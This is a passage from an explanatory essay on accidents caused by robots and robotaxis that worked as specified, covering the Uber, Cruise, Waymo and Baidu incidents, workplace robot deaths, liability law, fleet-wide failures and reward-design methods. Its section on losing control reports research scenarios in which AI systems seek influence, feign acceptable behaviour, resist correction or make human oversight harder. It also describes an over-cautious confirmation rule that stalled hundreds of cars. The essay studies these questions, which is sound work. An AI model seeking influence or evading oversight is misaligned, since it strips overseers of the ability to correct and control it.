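The car hit her at 39 mph, and its systems had reported no failure. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the one-second delay began. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which takes about 21 metres from 43 mph. Only instant full braking would have stopped it in time, but hard braking during that second would have made the impact much slower.

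Failures of perception and specification both contributed. The software could have projected her path across the road if it had labelled her a pedestrian from the start. Even with the changing labels, it would have had several seconds of evidence that something was crossing if it had kept her past positions. The delay was a specification failure regardless of how the software labelled her, because it made sense only if the operator was watching the road.

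For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, the operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reason to expect distraction, since it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

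Uber disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. The new software also kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber left Volvo's braking system on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much each change mattered.

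### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the company's cars were programmed to respond to a collision. A car would often pull over out of traffic but would sometimes stay where it was, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software did not handle a pedestrian lying low on the ground in front of the car. It classified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over.

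*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of its cameras showed the woman's lower legs throughout. The car stopped because her trapped body made a wheel spin, which triggered a different fallback. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

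Cruise found that the car would have stayed where it was if its collision detector had been corrected, so the perception error was necessary for the dragging. But the fallback also let the car move after a serious impact before anyone had looked at the scene. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian could have prevented the dragging. The industry calls the state that the car was programmed to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

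The specification also left out collisions between other road users. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but the software did not take this into account. Earlier, the robotaxi had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she walked across its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

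Cruise told the regulator that the car had "braked aggressively". According to Koopman's timeline, the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit the pedestrian, and braking as soon as she entered its lane would have avoided the collision.

Cruise reported that California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October and that the company paused all its driverless operations two days later. Cruise developed a software update for 950 driverless systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, closed its investigation after Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency had examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries.

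Cruise estimated that the flaw could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. During testing, an engineer could easily miss something so rare. But a fleet of 4,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in October 2026, would cover 10 million miles in 25 days if each car drove 100 miles a day.

### School buses in Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, this rule conflicted with instructions for Waymo's cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses.

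Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that a software release had changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this behaviour. Michigan Public (2025) reports that one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

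This is the clearest specification failure of the three. The cars had detected the buses and yielded to them, so their detection didn't need fixing. They wrongly predicted that they were blocking the bus, but Waymo responded by changing the ranking so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying still. The requirement to keep out of the way had been in the software before September without causing this problem. A flawed rule can therefore cause no harm until engineers change another component.

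Waymo had updated the affected cars by 17 November and issued a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so.

The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account and adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. The immediate cause this time was the assistant's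 wrong answer. The software was uncertain about what it had detected, and its fallback relied on one remote worker answering correctly.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The causes of the later incidents have not been determined. Koopman expects NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

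NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different Waymo recall, in May 2026, of cars that may slow down without stopping when they detect a flooded lane on a faster road. Here too, the car can detect the hazard and still respond wrongly.

### Forty-one deaths at work

Most robots work in factories, where the deaths look quite different. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched a national census of fatal injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", read the descriptions and confirmed 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41. In 32 of the 41, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person who died.

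Of the 41 descriptions, 24 mentioned maintenance, most often clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or tracing a fault. Ten descriptions mentioned a robot cell, cage or light curtain, the usual means of keeping people away from a moving arm. The number of guards that failed could be higher or lower than ten, because a description could mention a cage that worked properly or omit one that didn't. Layne recommends guarded areas and a complete power shutdown during non-routine work.

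The study had no category for unintended goals, so none of the 41 cases is recorded as one. An earlier investigation that Layne cites shows how such a case could go unnoticed. A worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him. The standard lesson is that someone should have cut the power first. But if the forklift's rule was to continue once its path was clear, the rule also failed to require that nobody be within reach. The published summary doesn't include the rule, so readers can't tell whether it had this flaw.

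Later data on injuries have the same limits. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period. About a fifth were for overexertion, which includes straining one's back while lifting robot parts, so many had nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. Suresh and colleagues also cite an earlier count, based on federal reports from 2015 to 2022, of 77 robot-related incidents that caused severe injuries. None of these figures measures the risk per robot or per hour of work.

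### Robotaxis beside human drivers

Waymo claims that its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do, 91% fewer that cause serious injuries and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported the company's figures in December 2025.

A comparison like this depends on matching the roads, times of day and definition of a crash. It also does not show how many of the nine come from a badly written rule, and the service would still be safer overall even if all of them did. The average can hide a particular weakness, such as how the cars respond to school buses, though human drivers do badly there too. The Austin district reported thousands of illegal passes in one school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. Human drivers also far outnumber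 Waymo's cars, and nobody has published how many stopped buses each group met, so the rates cannot be calculated.

Crash counts alone give little information about what a robot was doing. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a student near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that NTSB was still investigating. The crash belongs in the injury statistics, but its cause could be a specification failure, a perception error or a child who ran out too late for any driver to stop.

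### What the records leave out

A specification failure contributed to all three road cases. A perception error was also prominent in Tempe and San Francisco. None of the three is an established case of goal misgeneralisation. In the 41 deaths at work, maintenance is the most common circumstance, and unintended goals do not appear.

These counts are biased towards causes that investigators can find. In Tempe, the NTSB could identify the one-second delay because engineers had written it down and could explain their reason for it. Waymo could point to two requirements and the order between them. If a trained network had learned the wrong goal, investigators would find no written record of it. The log would contain sensor readings, labels and movements, and they might well record the harm as a perception error or an unexplained lapse. To find the goal, they would have to rerun the network in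 altered scenes, as researchers did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. None of these reports describes such a test.

What outsiders know about these incidents also depends on what companies disclose. Cruise played regulators a video that included the dragging, but its law firm found that nobody had pointed the dragging out to them. Cruise's published technical analysis is redacted in places. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the law firm represented both Cruise and General Motors and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Workplace records are even less detailed. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* acknowledges that injury databases lack detailed information on how robot incidents happen.

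### Engineering for hazards without a fault

Traditional safety engineering deals with the harm that can follow when a part breaks. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers such failures in road vehicle electronics in its standard ISO 26262. That standard does not cover a system that does what its engineers built it to do and still hurts someone, so ISO published a companion, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". Koopman uses the same term for the Cruise crash, where the commissioned technical report had found no hardware or software failure.

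ISO 21448 distinguishes insufficient specification from insufficient performance, which is close to the distinction between a specification failure and a perception error. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. They then sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them:

- For known hazardous scenarios, engineers change the function, restrict where the vehicle may operate, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
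- For unknown hazardous scenarios, they search through simulation, test driving and monitoring in service, and move what they find to the known group.

Jaywalking in Tempe was a known hazard. Uber's operators were trained for jaywalkers and told investigators that they routinely encountered them, yet the software had no goal for them. The San Francisco crash was harder to anticipate. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". A method that looks only for plausible events will miss some that happen. At Waymo, a routine update made a familiar scene hazardous, so engineers also need to repeat the analysis after they change the software.

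ISO 21448 cannot guarantee that the search is complete, so a car that had learned a wrong goal might still pass every scenario. It also covers only road vehicles. Factory robots come under ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The American standard R15.06 covers industrial arms, and R15.08 covers mobile robots.

Humanoids fit these standards badly. The usual response to danger from an industrial arm is to cut its power, but a humanoid without power falls over and may land on the person who shut it off. A humanoid that keeps its power and moves to regain its balance can be dangerous too, as the Unitree robot was when it struck a man during a fall. ISO therefore began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It was still being drafted in 2025, and ISO standards commonly take about three years to develop. Because it is for industrial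 sites, it would leave open most questions about robots in homes and on pavements.

### Who pays when nothing malfunctioned

In Europe, two laws will soon govern much of this. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027.

The Machinery Regulation sets conditions machines must meet before they are sold. It excludes ordinary road vehicles, which have their own approval system, but it would cover a factory arm and probably a pavement delivery robot. Manufacturers must assess the hazards of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and keep these machines within their defined task and space. People must be able to correct them at all times. The Regulation also requires recordings of how software-based safety systems reach their decisions. Manufacturers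 must keep these recordings for a year and hand them over to authorities that give a reason for requesting them.

Those recordings could help an investigator see what the safety system decided, such as when to brake, but they need not show what the rest of the robot was pursuing. It is also arguable whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose learning stopped in the factory.

The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person. It treats software as a product and does not require the victim to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can therefore be liable even if every component worked as designed. For example, if a delivery robot's cost function makes it pass dangerously close to pedestrians, the design can be the defect.

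Victims still have to prove the defect and its link to their injury. The Directive lets a court presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, but that is little help to someone hurt by a robot that worked as programmed. Two other provisions help more. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and a defect is at least likely.

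A company that substantially modifies a robot can count as its manufacturer. This might apply to a care home or its contractor if it retrains a robot arm on its own demonstrations and gives the arm a wrong goal in the process, though courts would have to decide how much retraining is substantial.

The Directive also keeps a defence, which member states may restrict, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A manufacturer whose robot learned an unintended goal might use this defence, arguing that no available test would have revealed that particular goal. It would have more trouble arguing that the danger was unknown, because researchers have been publishing demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation since 2021.

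### The responsibility gap

Compensation does not settle who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. On the traditional view, people are responsible for what a machine does if they can control it or predict its behaviour. The makers of a learning machine can do neither completely, because its behaviour comes partly from experience. It seems unfair to blame them for something they could not foresee, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

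The three road cases don't fit this argument well, because each involves decisions by identifiable people. Uber's managers chose one operator instead of two, and its engineers chose the one-second delay. Cruise's engineers let the car move before a person had looked. They did not intend the harm, but they could have asked what would happen if the operator looked away or the collision detector was wrong.

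The aftermath of the Tempe crash suggests another danger, that blame settles on the person nearest the machine. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as a car's front end absorbs an impact. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it described the operator's inattention as a typical effect of automation and found that Uber had failed to guard against it. The remote worker who answered "No" about the bus in Austin could be blamed in a similar way.

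Matthias's argument is stronger for a learned goal. Suppose the medicine robot's developers had also tested it in two hundred real streets and found nothing wrong, but the robot later gave heart tablets to a neighbour who stood nearer the door. They could not have predicted that delivery, but they knew when they released the robot that they had only partly tested its goal. They also chose where to release it and whether a person would check the recipient. They can be held responsible for those choices. If the choices were reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the neighbour's poisoning, as with some accidents that involve no robot. The manufacturer may still have to pay.

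## What happens when a whole society relies on the same robots

A delivery robot might learn to stop on dropped kerbs, the ramps that wheelchair users need to cross the road, because they are the easiest places to park. One such robot would be a nuisance on one street. But if a city had 10,000 copies, each making 20 deliveries a day and blocking a dropped kerb for two minutes per delivery, the fleet would block kerbs for a total of about 6,700 hours every day. Wheelchair users couldn't avoid the problem by choosing another street, because every copy would have the same habit.

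The habit also becomes harder to undo as people rely more on the robots. Once the pharmacies have dismissed their couriers and closed their counters, a council that suspended the robots would leave patients without medicine. The council may also see no reason to suspend them if it judges the service by on-time deliveries, which the quick parking helps, or by complaints, which may even fall as wheelchair users give up going out.

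Robots can share cloud services and underlying models as well as a policy. Sinha and colleagues expect thousands of general-purpose robots to work across homes and city infrastructure. Many of these robots' models are too large to run on the robot, so they depend on cloud computing. Developers also often build them on large models whose training data they cannot fully inspect. Sinha and colleagues discuss how attackers could exploit both dependencies, but a cloud outage or a flaw inherited from an underlying model could also affect a whole fleet without an attack.

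### One failure a day, or ten thousand at once

*Common-cause failure* means that many machines fail together because they share a design, a model or a service. Take 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one robot fails per day, and the probability of exactly k failures is very nearly

1 / (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718. No robot fails on 37% of days, and exactly one fails on another 37%. The chance of ten or more failures on one day is about 0.00000011, roughly one in ten million, so a city would expect such a day about once in 25,000 years.

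Now suppose all the robots fail on the same trigger, such as a date that the software mishandles. Each robot still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the fleet still averages one failure a day. But no robot fails for about 27 years, and then all 10,000 fail together.

Failures do more harm when they happen together because people can only clear up so many at a time. Suppose a city has 20 crews, and a failed robot blocks the pavement until a crew spends half an hour removing it. At one failure a day, robots block the pavement for a total of 5,000 hours over 10,000 days. If 10,000 robots fail at once, the crews need 250 hours to clear them, which is more than ten days of work around the clock. Each robot then blocks the pavement for about 125 hours on average, and the total is 1.25 million hours, 250 times as much as when the failures are spread out.

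Most real fleets will have both independent failures and failures from a shared trigger, and even a small proportion of shared failures accounts for most of the risk that many robots fail on the same day. If only 1% of each robot's risk comes from the shared trigger, all 10,000 robots are about ten times as likely to fail on the same day as ten are by coincidence.

A good safety record does little to rule out the whole fleet failing at once. The fleet in which every failure is shared has an 83% chance of running for five years without a failure, and it would look much safer than the fleet that loses a robot on most days.

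### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's cars added to the congestion because they are programmed to wait for a reply. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

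Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of retrievals at 63. (It also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but appears to have confused stops with cars.) Waymo says some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

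Most cars got through most intersections without a long wait. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, fewer than one in four of those crossings would have involved a long stop.

The city gave its account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments. SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. An ambulance that encountered a disabled Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called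 the company about it was still on hold ten minutes later. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold.

The two accounts differ in places. Waymo reports no notable issues during the first hours, but firefighters sent to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking the units behind them and had to move it. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, while the city documents at least four such incidents. The city also admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and most of them had nothing to do with robotaxis.

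A simple queue shows how a cautious rule could do this. Suppose that 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes over seven minutes to answer. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car.

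This can happen without any part of the cars breaking. Waymo established the confirmation rule during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and the rule had worked in smaller outages. Waiting at a dark signal may well be safest for a single car, but the rule took no account of how many others were already waiting, which made it a specification failure when hundreds of cars needed the same few people. Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so somebody might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

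Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in these requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The city is more worried about an earthquake, when fires, broken roads and evacuations would happen at once and the fleet might be much larger.

### Wuhan, closed roads and floods

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the cars.

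By late July, neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed why the cars stopped, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Analysts quoted by TechNode suspected that a fault in cloud communication or in the software had triggered a "safe stop" in every car. If they are right, a malfunction started the incident and a fallback turned it into a traffic jam, much as a fallback did in San Francisco.

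Copies of one policy can also make the same mistake without stopping. In April and May 2026, at least 13 Waymo cars drove into closed work zones on American freeways, seven of them in the San Francisco area on a single day, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Seven unrelated human drivers would seldom misread the same kind of closure within a day, although people do make mistakes together in conditions such as fog. Waymo recalled the software of nearly 3,900 cars in June. On 5 November, three more cars entered a closed section of Highway 101.

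Later that month, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in the road. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company suspended service across the city on 18 November. The published accounts don't establish whether the cars were waiting for confirmation this time.

### Losing control without a revolt

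These stoppages lasted hours, and people remained in charge throughout. Some researchers think that people could slowly lose that control as they come to depend on AI, even if no machine rebels.

"What failure looks like" (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two routes to failure. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than those that are hard to measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than safety, and profit is easier to measure than whether a company benefits anyone. People notice problems and add better measures, but the systems become good at satisfying those too. Each measure improves while people understand less of what is going on, until human reasoning has little influence on where society is heading. The kerb-blocking robots are a small example, since both of the council's measures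 can improve as the streets get worse for some residents.

Christiano's second route does involve systems that work against people. Training might produce some that seek influence because influence helps them score well, and these would behave acceptably for as long as that helped them gain influence. He suggests that the breakdown could come during a war, a natural disaster or some other shock, when one automated system after another fails and society depends on them too heavily to recover. San Francisco's power cut was similar in that the cars failed together when the city could least spare people to deal with them, but nothing about it suggests that the cars were seeking influence.

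"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power slowly. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to run them. A company has to attract workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines do this work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use them, and one that holds back may lose to its competitors. People then lose bargaining power as workers, and later perhaps as citizens. These losses reinforce each other, because the companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence the laws and public debate that might have restrained them.

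This argument doesn't require an AI system to disobey, or any single machine or company to take over. In Williamson's story, by contrast, the humanoids take over by serving people too well. Most of the argument concerns software, but robots matter because they could replace people in physical work that software cannot do, including policing and soldiering.

The steps have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

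| Step | Evidence so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Machines pursue what people measure and neglect the rest | Proofs and simulations; the road accidents show gaps in rules | Supported, but nobody knows how common it is in service |
| Copies of one system fail together | San Francisco and the freeway work zones; probably Wuhan | Observed |
| Companies and cities give robots more of the work | Rising sales and growing fleets | Observed, on a small scale |
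| People lose the means to take the work back | None from these stoppages, since the cities still had drivers and buses | Conjecture for robots |
| Institutions neglect people whose work they no longer need | Comparison with states that live on oil and depend little on taxpayers | Conjecture |
| Robots seek influence or resist correction in ordinary use | Theory, and shutdown tests mostly in software | Conjecture |
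| The loss of control becomes permanent | None | Conjecture |

Sinha and colleagues take seriously the possibility that robots could seek influence. They note that a robot, unlike a chatbot, could accumulate material resources or alter its surroundings to make human oversight harder. They also expect the incentive to seek influence to grow when robots work for long periods under uncertainty, because spare resources help them deal with surprises. They reason from instrumental goals, though, and give no example of a deployed robot that has done this.

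It isn't fair to dismiss the later steps for being conjecture, since nobody could have observed them yet. But they all have to happen. If each of the four steps marked as conjecture had an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 1 in 16. The slow route doesn't need influence-seeking robots, leaving three steps and a probability of 1 in 8 on the same assumption. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and they depend almost entirely on the chance assigned to each step.

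### Why AI may be a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the opposite view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly, but over decades and through people's decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing something and using it. Researchers may improve a method within months, but companies then have to turn it into products, customers have to try them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors brought factories only modest gains until owners rearranged the buildings and retrained the workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and most slowly where mistakes can kill, because regulators, insurers and customers demand proof of safety there. Much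 of that proof can only come from gradually operating in the real world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people must lose control of machines as the machines become more capable. A system's power depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do, so a very capable system may have little power. Engineers already control complex systems with monitoring, audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs, none of which requires a person to be cleverer than the machine. Companies have a reason to use these methods, because a system that nobody can control is hard to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to shift towards specifying and supervising what AI does.

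The same gradual process should expose bad goals. If a robot misinterprets what people want, its owners would notice in low-stakes tasks and be unlikely to put it in charge of a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor still worry about accidents, inequality and concentrated power, but they regard these as problems for ordinary policy. They favour making society resilient over drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence.

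Robotaxis fit much of this account. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and had about 4,000 cars seventeen years later. Institutions also responded to incidents. After the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and resumed only after a review of the whole industry ended in late June. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state six days after three of them entered the work zone on Highway 101. Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways across the country, and KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) reports that the company had already sent a software update to its entire fleet.

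### Can institutions adapt fast enough?

One answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that changes in robots' behaviour can spread quickly even if the robots themselves spread slowly. Building a fleet takes years, but the software release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses reached most of them around the middle of a single month. With electricity, nobody could change how every motor in a country behaved overnight. Robot fleets may also start to grow faster if Waymo's planned expansion goes ahead.

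Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that fast updates also help with repairs. Waymo can correct a mistake in every car at once, while nobody can retrain every human driver. But the June recall did not keep the cars out of closed roads in November, so how well a quick update works depends on how well the engineers understand the problem.

To learn from failures, institutions also need to find out about them. Waymo volunteered the number of stops in San Francisco, but the city still can't see its detailed reports on where each stop happened and how long it lasted, because Waymo claims they are confidential. In China, outsiders can't check whether the review dealt with the cause of the Wuhan stoppage, because they don't know the cause. Habits that don't add to accident counts, like parking on dropped kerbs, may never prompt a review.

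Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulators, courts and markets to adapt, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these same institutions would lose their reason to serve people. If that happened, past successes at adapting would be poor evidence about the future. However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires institutions to let this happen over many years, while voters who still had power watched their own position get worse. People have often used that power to protect themselves against new technology, though they have been slower to do so where the harm was spread thinly or the benefits were large.

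The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view for robots now in service. Fleets are small, regulators can stop them, and nothing suggests that regulators have begun to neglect the public because robots do people's work. That could change if people gave up the alternatives to robots, even if robots became no more capable. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that during the power cut, Mayor Daniel Lurie telephoned Waymo's co-chief executive and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately". Waymo complied, and San Francisco still had buses, taxis and people who could drive. If the city had given those up, the mayor would have had to choose between blocked streets and no transport.

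## How unintended goals can be prevented, found and contained

Ordering a fleet of robots off the streets stops harm from any cause, but only after the harm has begun, and it also stops the robots' useful work. Engineers can act earlier if they know the cause, because the cause determines which fix will work. If a medicine robot learned to serve whoever stands nearest the door even though its reward was correct, improving the reward won't help. More varied training won't help a cleaning robot whose reward counts hidden dirt as removed. A filter that blocks dangerous movements can limit the damage in both cases, but only if the harm comes from a dangerous movement.

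### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who trains a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass, and to prefer dirt. The real terrain also contains lava, which she never considered, so the robot may drive into it.

Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what she meant. It assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that work well in the training environment:

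P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is larger for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. No training path touched lava, so a true reward that punishes lava explains the engineer's choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about the reward for lava, though it becomes fairly sure about the reward for grass.

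The uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it. Suppose a delivery robot trained on dry pavements meets wet concrete. Crossing takes 20 seconds, going round takes 30, and the robot loses a point each second. The true reward for crossing wet concrete might be −50, 0 or +50, with equal probability. On average, crossing scores −20 and going round scores −30, so a robot that plans with the average drives across. In the worst case, crossing scores −70, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning.

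The method was tested on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. Robots that used it avoided lava much better than robots that took the written reward literally, even without a lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when another program first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. The literal robots did worse because that program sometimes labelled lava as the target. For robots using the method, the sorting made it harder to infer the reward, because the method had to find one that matched behaviour planned on the sorted terrain and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

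A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids new things that would be good. The candidate rewards must include one close to the true reward, and the calculation requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and then combines them, which is less work than writing one reward that fits everywhere.

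In principle, inverse reward design suits a humanoid robot that trained alone on an empty floor, because the method is meant for situations that training didn't include, such as contact with a person. But if the robot fell, it would have to detect the person and compare its options during the fall.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers who can't list everything worth protecting can penalise large effects in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an effect by how much it changes the robot's ability to do other things. A robot that breaks a factory machine spoils many possible jobs at once, probably including the one its designers really meant. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, replaces the written reward with

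R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

- R(s, a) is the written reward for taking action a in situation s.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could expect to collect under some other reward, number i, if it took action a now and pursued that reward from then on.
- ∅ means doing nothing, so the penalty adds up how far the action changes the robot's prospects compared with waiting.
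- The scale is the robot's total prospects if it waits. Dividing by it turns the penalty into a proportion.
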